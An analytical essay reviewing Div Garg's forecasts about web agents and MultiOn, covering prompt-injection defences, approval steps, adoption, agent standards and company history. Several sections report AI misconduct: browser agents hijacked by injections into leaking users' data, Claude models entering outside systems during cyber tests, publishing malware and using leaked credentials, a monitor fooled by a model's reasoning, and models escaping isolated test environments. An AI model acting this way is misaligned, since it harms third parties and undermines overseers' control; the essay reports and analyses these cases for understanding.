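Claude Opus 5 improved on this in July 2026, and Anthropic found that the model's largest gains on agent safety tests were in resisting injection. According to The Decoder, attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios, and in a more general test they succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the previous Opus model. The browser result is impressive but doesn't mean the risk is zero. If attacks worked in 1% of such scenarios, there would still be about a 27% chance of seeing none succeed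 in 129 ($0.99^{129} \approx 0.27$).

Other products are further behind. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes tests the University of Washington ran on seven AI browsers early that year. In four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent read the user's data from another site. Browsers have mostly prevented ordinary websites from doing this since 1995.

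OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly advised developers that month to limit the damage an injection can do instead of counting on a complete fix. Garg's claim that his classifiers could catch any injection now looks much too confident. His restrictions on what the agent could do without asking were closer to the centre's advice.

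### Mistakes that users can undo

Garg wanted to start where mistakes would do the least harm. MultiOn served consumers before companies because he thought companies had more at risk. He kept the beta closed instead of releasing the extension to everyone in Chrome's store, and planned a launch at Stanford before anything wider. He said one error by an agent this general might set off a chain reaction that his team couldn't stop in time. He also described an approval step in which the agent would stop at checkout, send the user a screenshot and wait for a yes before paying.

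Labenz asked how many bad outcomes per million users would be acceptable, but Garg didn't give a number. He said a self-driving car had to be 99.999% accurate because it could kill someone, while a web agent might send a wrong message or make a slightly wrong purchase. The user could return the purchase, or apologise for the message and blame the agent, which Garg thought people would find funny. Labenz was also inclined to be permissive, since he thought the public demanded too much of self-driving cars.

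This argument is reasonable for accidents, since a wrong burger costs a few dollars. Even so, at 99% accuracy a million orders would include 10,000 wrong ones that somebody has to sort out, compared with 10 at Garg's standard for cars. The argument fails for attacks, because an attacker chooses what goes wrong. Attackers hijack agents to take money or data, and the user can't undo those losses by asking for a refund.

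By December 2024 Garg put much more weight on irreversible actions. He said that much of what agents do involves them, and that his team had spent a good amount of time on how to detect them. He thought a small model could handle a reversible step, but that the agent should verify everything before an irreversible one, even if this took 20 minutes. When booking a flight, he said, it should also ask the user about times, airlines and stops.

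This rule is better than relying on returns, and it uses the extra computing where a mistake would be most serious. But it can still miss leaks. In the University of Washington tests, the agent did harm by reading data, which looks like the safest thing an agent can do, and once an agent has revealed data to a thief, the leak can't be undone.

Asking for approval may also work less well as people run more agents. Garg hoped that people would one day run 100 at once. If each agent stopped for permission three times a day, their owner would have 300 requests to answer each day, and would probably start approving them without reading them.

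### What happened to users' corrections?

In January 2024 Garg promised that MultiOn would not train on the logged-in accounts of its actual users, "at least" not directly. It would use mostly public data, along with data from testers and volunteers. He worried that a model trained on one person's private information might reveal it to someone else, and gave Gmail's autocomplete as an example of the risk. The promise is hard to reconcile with his earlier plan to train on users' corrections.

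But many of the most useful corrections would come from logged-in accounts. When Labenz clicked the GitHub search result that the agent had failed on, the model could learn where to click, but the page also showed his teammate's username. Labenz pointed out that a company can remove credit card numbers fairly easily, but it is much harder to say what would make someone's email anonymous.

Garg didn't say how many of the millions of trajectories MultiOn later collected came from ordinary users, or what those users had agreed to. He may well have kept his promise, but he gave no details that would let an outsider check. MultiOn could have relied on volunteers, or used each person's corrections only in that person's prompts and not to train a shared model. Garg had mentioned learning through prompts as an option in 2023.

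### Rules for a runaway agent

Labenz also asked in 2023 about agents that escape human control. Garg wanted a kill switch, explicit limits on which sites an agent could visit and what it could do there, and a ban on agents accessing their own source code. He admitted that the existing kill switch was really the API budget, so the agent stopped when its OpenAI credit ran out. At MultiOn's maximum of 10 cents a step, $20 would buy 200 steps, and an agent needs far fewer than that to send a payment.

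Garg feared that an agent able to rewrite its own code could "self evolve" or find somebody's API key online and start using it. Not all developers have followed his rule. OpenClaw, for example, can write new skills for itself and modify its own code.

Much more capable models have since caused real harm without rewriting themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models entered outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 systems installed, then used leaked credentials to get into a security company's database. This resembles Garg's fear about the API key.

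A kill switch would have helped only if someone had known to use it. Anthropic found the incidents by searching its records afterwards, and one from January 2026 became known only in August.

Limiting access would have done more. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But isolation can fail, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions that several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment. Isolation is also no use for a web agent, which has to be online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there as well.

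Anthropic found no sign that the models in its four incidents had goals beyond the assigned task, and the models didn't try to hide what they had done. It blamed recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that the systems were real. In 2023, MultiOn's instruction never to give up helped a weak agent get past a confusing menu, but a stronger agent with the same persistence may keep going when it ought to stop. In a later simulation of one such situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

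Garg's idea of checking actions before they run holds up best. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour when the company tested them on the incidents, and the classifiers in its coding product would have blocked two of the three incidents it studied closely. But a monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case, because it classified the systems as simulated based on the model's reasoning.

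## Did agents spread as Garg predicted?

Agents improved about as fast as Garg expected, but ordinary people adopted them much more slowly. The table lists his main forecasts from the three interviews.

| Date | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Simple tasks ready for non-technical users in three months | Wrong |
| July 2023 | Human-level assistance possible in a couple of years | Less than a year early on one major test, too optimistic for everyday use |
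| January 2024 | Agents complement human assistants in 2024 | Right |
| January 2024 | Agents replace professional help in "maybe 2025 or even more" | Too vague to fail |
| January 2024 | An open model comes close to GPT-4 in 2024 | Right |
| December 2024 | Agent applications multiply in early 2025 | Right |
| December 2024 | Jarvis-like assistants start to work in 2025 and go mainstream | Half right: they started to work, but few people used them |

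Garg's best forecast was about open models, because it had a deadline and could have been proved wrong. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and it matched the original GPT-4 on most standard tests.

The three-month forecast was clearly wrong. Six months later, MultiOn was still in private beta, and its agent still had trouble with errands that involved two websites. Labenz had also been too optimistic.

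Garg made a safer prediction when he told The Cognitive Revolution that agents would complement human assistants in 2024, because they weren't good enough to do more. He expected executive assistants to be among the first heavy users, because they already knew which chores they wanted to hand over. But he thought agents would be most useful to people who had never been able to afford an assistant. Garg grew up in India, where household help is cheap and common, and he suggested this might be why delegating chores felt natural to him.

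### Better agents, few regular users

Agents improved quickly on OSWorld, a test of 369 tasks on a real desktop computer. People complete about 72% of the tasks. Claude scored 14.9% in October 2024, a month before Garg's third interview. OpenAI's first web agent, Operator, reached 38.1% in January 2025, and GPT-5.4 passed the human score in March 2026 with 75.0%. Later models scored higher. Garg's "couple of years" from July 2023 would have ended in mid-2025, so on this test his prediction was less than a year too early.

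Agents also got better at learning unfamiliar environments by trial and error, which Garg had called the main thing they lacked. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent must explore an unknown environment and work out the goal without written instructions. These environments aren't websites, but the gap between the scores supports Garg's view that an agent needs to remember what it has tried.

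Companies also released many agent products. Operator came out within two months of Garg's forecast, for subscribers paying $200 a month. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and Perplexity released Comet, a browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI's browser, Atlas, followed in October. GeekWire described the start-up Pokee AI, which raised $12 million in 2025, as one of many new companies building agents.

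Use of ChatGPT agent fell from about 4 million weekly users soon after its launch to fewer than 1 million within months, according to The Information. ChatGPT as a whole had about 800 million weekly users that October, so at most one in 200 of them was using the agent regularly.

Labenz had described part of the problem in January 2024, when he said that people didn't know what to ask agents for. Asking an agent to search Google only added a step to something they could do themselves, and complicated requests usually failed. Better models have made many more tasks possible since then, but a user still has to find one that is tedious enough to delegate and safe enough to leave unsupervised. The security problems of browser agents made safe tasks harder to find.

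Garg was disappointed too. In early 2025 he told Cerebral Valley that most people who had tried agents were let down, and that Operator was "more of a toy". In an April 2026 interview for Entrepreneur, Shibu's *OpenAI Offered Me a Million Dollar Job. I Said No*, he said that agents still often failed.

The closest match to Garg's Jarvis forecast came from Google. In December 2024 he had given the examples of booking a flight and making a dentist's appointment. TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026) reported in September that Pixel 11 owners could test having Gemini make calls for them. Two months later Google began offering it free in six countries, including the United States, India and Japan, and *Your Next Caller Might Be an AI on Hold. Don't Hang Up* (Rosenberg, 2026) described a Gemini that could also pay bills and finish other tasks. This is the kind of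 assistant Garg had in mind nearly two years earlier, though it is still unknown how many people will use it.

Garg made a bolder forecast to Cerebral Valley, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive within three years, by early 2028, and perhaps sooner. He defined it as a superhuman assistant that could also act with close to 99% accuracy. In September 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman said he thought so too, but the AGI Society pointed out that neither had defined it. Garg's accuracy requirement makes his definition usefully stricter than most, since a brilliant model that sometimes books the wrong flight wouldn't meet it.

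### Would websites let agents in?

In January 2024 Garg said that reactions to agents had been mostly positive, citing daily messages from businesses asking to use MultiOn for marketing, outreach and signing up customers. But a business that wants to use an agent itself can still block other people's agents from its website.

By December Garg expected merchants to put up some resistance at first but cooperate in the long run. He told The Cognitive Revolution that they cared about revenue and user numbers, and that agents could help with both. Labenz thought Instacart might welcome agents because it wants people to shop however they like, while Ticketmaster or StubHub might ban them to protect their margins. Labenz was wrong about StubHub, at least at first. When OpenAI launched Operator two months later, it named both Instacart and StubHub among the companies it was working with.

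Amazon was much less welcoming, and in November 2025 it sued Perplexity over Comet, whose agent could shop from a customer's logged-in Amazon account. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and wanted Perplexity to identify the agent. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a user should have the same access as the user. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred Comet from customers' Amazon accounts, reasoning that it had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month.

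The dispute matters for Garg's original design because MultiOn's Chrome extension also worked inside accounts the user had already opened. Amazon had invested in MultiOn through its Alexa Fund, and MultiOn illustrated its funding announcement with the agent buying books on Amazon.

Amazon has a financial reason to turn away shopping agents, even though they bring paying customers. It also sells advertising, which brought in about $56 billion in 2024, and ads have little effect on an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable kettle. Amazon doesn't object to all shopping agents. In April 2025 it began testing its own, Buy for Me, which buys from other companies' websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app. Garg's argument that everyone wins didn't address who would control the relationship with the customer.

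Garg foresaw part of the likely solution. In January 2024 he hoped that websites would recognise a MultiOn agent and let it in because they trusted the company behind it. That can work only if agents identify themselves and websites can reliably verify their identity.

### Special lanes for agents

Labenz thought agents shouldn't always have to use web pages. The sliders and menus on a travel site such as Kayak usually send their settings to an application programming interface (API), which lets programs exchange structured data. To find an evening flight, a web agent has to locate the right slider, drag it and check where it landed. It could instead request non-stop flights after 6 p.m. through the API, which would take fewer actions and so leave fewer errors to compound. Labenz conceded that nobody could arrange this for every website, but he thought it would work in a partnership with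 one company.

Garg replied by comparing web agents to self-driving cars. A self-driving car would be easiest to build if every highway had a special lane full of sensors for it to follow. But building the lanes might take ten years of politics and persuasion, so the car companies taught their cars to use ordinary roads. He thought web agents should likewise learn to use websites made for people, and that special infrastructure could come later.

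Garg agreed that Labenz's idea was technically possible and had considered proposing an open standard himself. He thought the obstacles were mostly commercial. A company would have to know who was calling its API and protect it against misuse. It would also have to overrule its product teams, who had spent years tuning the website for human users.

Anthropic had released such a standard two days before Garg recorded the interview, though neither he nor his interviewer mentioned it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives AI models a common way to call outside tools and data sources. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google and Microsoft followed that spring. By December 2025, Anthropic had counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers, each offering tools, and had handed the protocol to a foundation under the Linux Foundation.

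Garg had expected this to take several years, which was too pessimistic for the protocol itself. The analogy to a special lane made the job look harder than it was. A lane is useless until it covers most of a journey, but a company can use an MCP server the day it builds one, whatever its competitors do. He was right about coverage, because 10,000 servers are a tiny fraction of the web. An agent booking a table at a small restaurant still has to use the ordinary website or phone the restaurant as Gemini does.

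Work on identity and payment started later and produced several standards at once. In September 2025 OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets a customer buy from a merchant inside ChatGPT. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same month, uses signed records of what the customer authorised, so a merchant can check that the customer approved a purchase. Visa followed in October with a way for merchants to tell approved agents from other bots. Garg had told Cerebral Valley early in 2025 that his new company wanted to build standards for identity, payments and trust, but companies that already handled the payments or had the customers were better placed to do it.

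### Logins without passwords

Garg twice claimed to have solved a problem that still troubles agent builders. An agent running on a company's servers can't simply use the accounts a user already has open, as MultiOn's browser extension can. In July 2023 he told The Cognitive Revolution that MultiOn had "cracked" this with an elegant method, but that it was too early to explain it. In January 2024 he said he could use his LinkedIn account through MultiOn on his phone without the system knowing or storing his password. He expected to launch the feature very soon and again wouldn't explain how it worked.

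The claim is plausible. After a login, a website normally gives the browser a session token, a small piece of data that keeps the user logged in. MultiOn could have used such a token without seeing the password, or sent the agent's actions through a browser the user had left open. But a thief who steals a token can often get into the account until the token expires, so not storing passwords doesn't make the method safe.

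Ten months later, Labenz had to supply a confirmation code in an Instacart test, but this doesn't disprove the claim because the test involved a new account. When Labenz asked about authentication in the third interview, however, Garg pointed to outside providers such as Anon and called the field immature, which is hard to reconcile with having a general solution of his own. OpenAI used a simpler method for Operator, having users take over the browser to log in.

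### Digital chores

Garg thought agents would remove what he called "digital chores", the repetitive online work that people do only because software is bad at it. He compared agents to computers, which he said ended the job of operating a typewriter but created more jobs than they destroyed, including programming, which hardly anyone had foreseen. He expected people to find new work managing, teaching and programming agents. An executive assistant, for example, would tell an agent what to do on each of a hundred services instead of clicking through them.

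The weak point in Garg's argument is the assumption that people will keep the coordinating work. His reason in 2023 was that models couldn't plan reliably, though he thought this might change in a couple of years. Models have since become much better at planning and can direct other agents, so his reason is weaker now. The typewriter comparison also concerns the total number of jobs, and typists who lost theirs didn't necessarily become programmers.

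Employment studies from 2026 can't settle whether agents spread as Garg predicted. Some found fewer young people working in the jobs most exposed to AI, while others found no broad effect on hiring. The studies measure exposure to AI in general, not to web agents, which few people used regularly.

### Would the big labs leave room?

In December 2024 Labenz asked how a small agent company could survive against Anthropic and OpenAI. Garg answered that labs with enormous budgets wanted to build general capabilities and weren't interested in narrow products. He said a start-up should pick one problem and solve it well, as Perplexity had done with search and Cursor with programming.

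The labs were more interested than Garg thought. OpenAI had added web search to ChatGPT a month before the interview, in direct competition with Perplexity. Anthropic released its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with Codex in May.

Garg's advice to start-ups was still sound. Cursor passed $1 billion in annualised revenue in November 2025 despite competing with the companies whose models it used. Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, is an even better example of a narrow product. Dina (2026) reported in *Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents* that the US insurer would use them for calls about dental benefits, payments and claim checks. A general lab might not want to tailor this kind of work for each customer. But Garg most wanted to build a personal assistant for everyone, a product that every large AI company wants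 to own.

### From MultiOn to AGI, Inc.

MultiOn had plenty of money for a small start-up. Its funding announcement gave no amount, but company copy in a designer's portfolio on Contra mentions $20 million at a $100 million valuation. Garg told Shibu that MultiOn raised over $30 million altogether. He told Cerebral Valley that the company had started with consumers but worked mostly on tools for developers and businesses in 2024.

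The founders then went separate ways. YesPress' *The Man Who Made the AI Say "Please"*, an unsigned profile of Garg's co-founder Omar Shaya, reports that MultiOn changed its name to Please in January 2025. One of Shaya's reasons was that people kept mispronouncing "MultiOn". Under Shaya, Please became a planning app for creative professionals.

Product Hunt's *Please* (2025) gives the launch date as 18 December 2025 and describes an app in which AI helped with planning and human professionals completed tasks on demand. The company had set out to automate an assistant's errands, but was now supplying people to do them. A later version of App Store's *Please* replaces the mention of professionals with "seamless collaboration". It gives no reason for the change, so it does not establish that AI had taken over their work.

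MultiOn's legal name in 2023 was the AGI company, Inc., which Garg had registered partly because he was amused to find it available. He kept the name when he left and used it for the research lab he spun out of MultiOn. He said someone had offered him $10 million for the name. The shared history has caused some confusion, and G2's software directory entry, *MultiOn*, lists MultiOn as AGI, Inc.'s phone agent.

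AGI, Inc. began with agent research and REAL Bench, then turned to an assistant that operates a phone by voice command. It raised $8 million in June 2025. By April 2026 Garg was describing the assistant to Shibu as "Siri, but it actually works" and hoped to make individual apps unnecessary. He said the company was working with Samsung and had about 500,000 people on its waiting list. He also said it had at least $1 million in revenue and expected around $20 million that year.

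The waiting list was more than 16 times as long as MultiOn's in late 2023, which shows that people still like the idea. The list is weak evidence of use, because signing up is free and the company gave people referral codes. Revenue is better evidence, but it was still small, and the $20 million figure was another forecast.

Metacast's *Div Garg, AGI Inc. Founder & CEO on Everyday AGI Agents* (2026), a podcast listing, credits the company with topping OSWorld and a similar phone test, AndroidWorld, but gives no scores. Garg told Shibu that the system had been good at tasks of under about 50 steps but easily made mistakes in workflows of 1,000 steps or more. Some users had tried it on online transactions and complex company systems, and one complained that it had messed up their Amazon cloud account. The company responded by giving clearer guidelines on what the product was ready for and doing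 more work on safety.

In that interview Garg called his product essentially the only one of its kind on the market. Seven months later Google was offering a free assistant that could make calls and pay bills. Garg's agent may still be better at working across apps, but he now has to persuade people to choose it over one from the company that makes Android.
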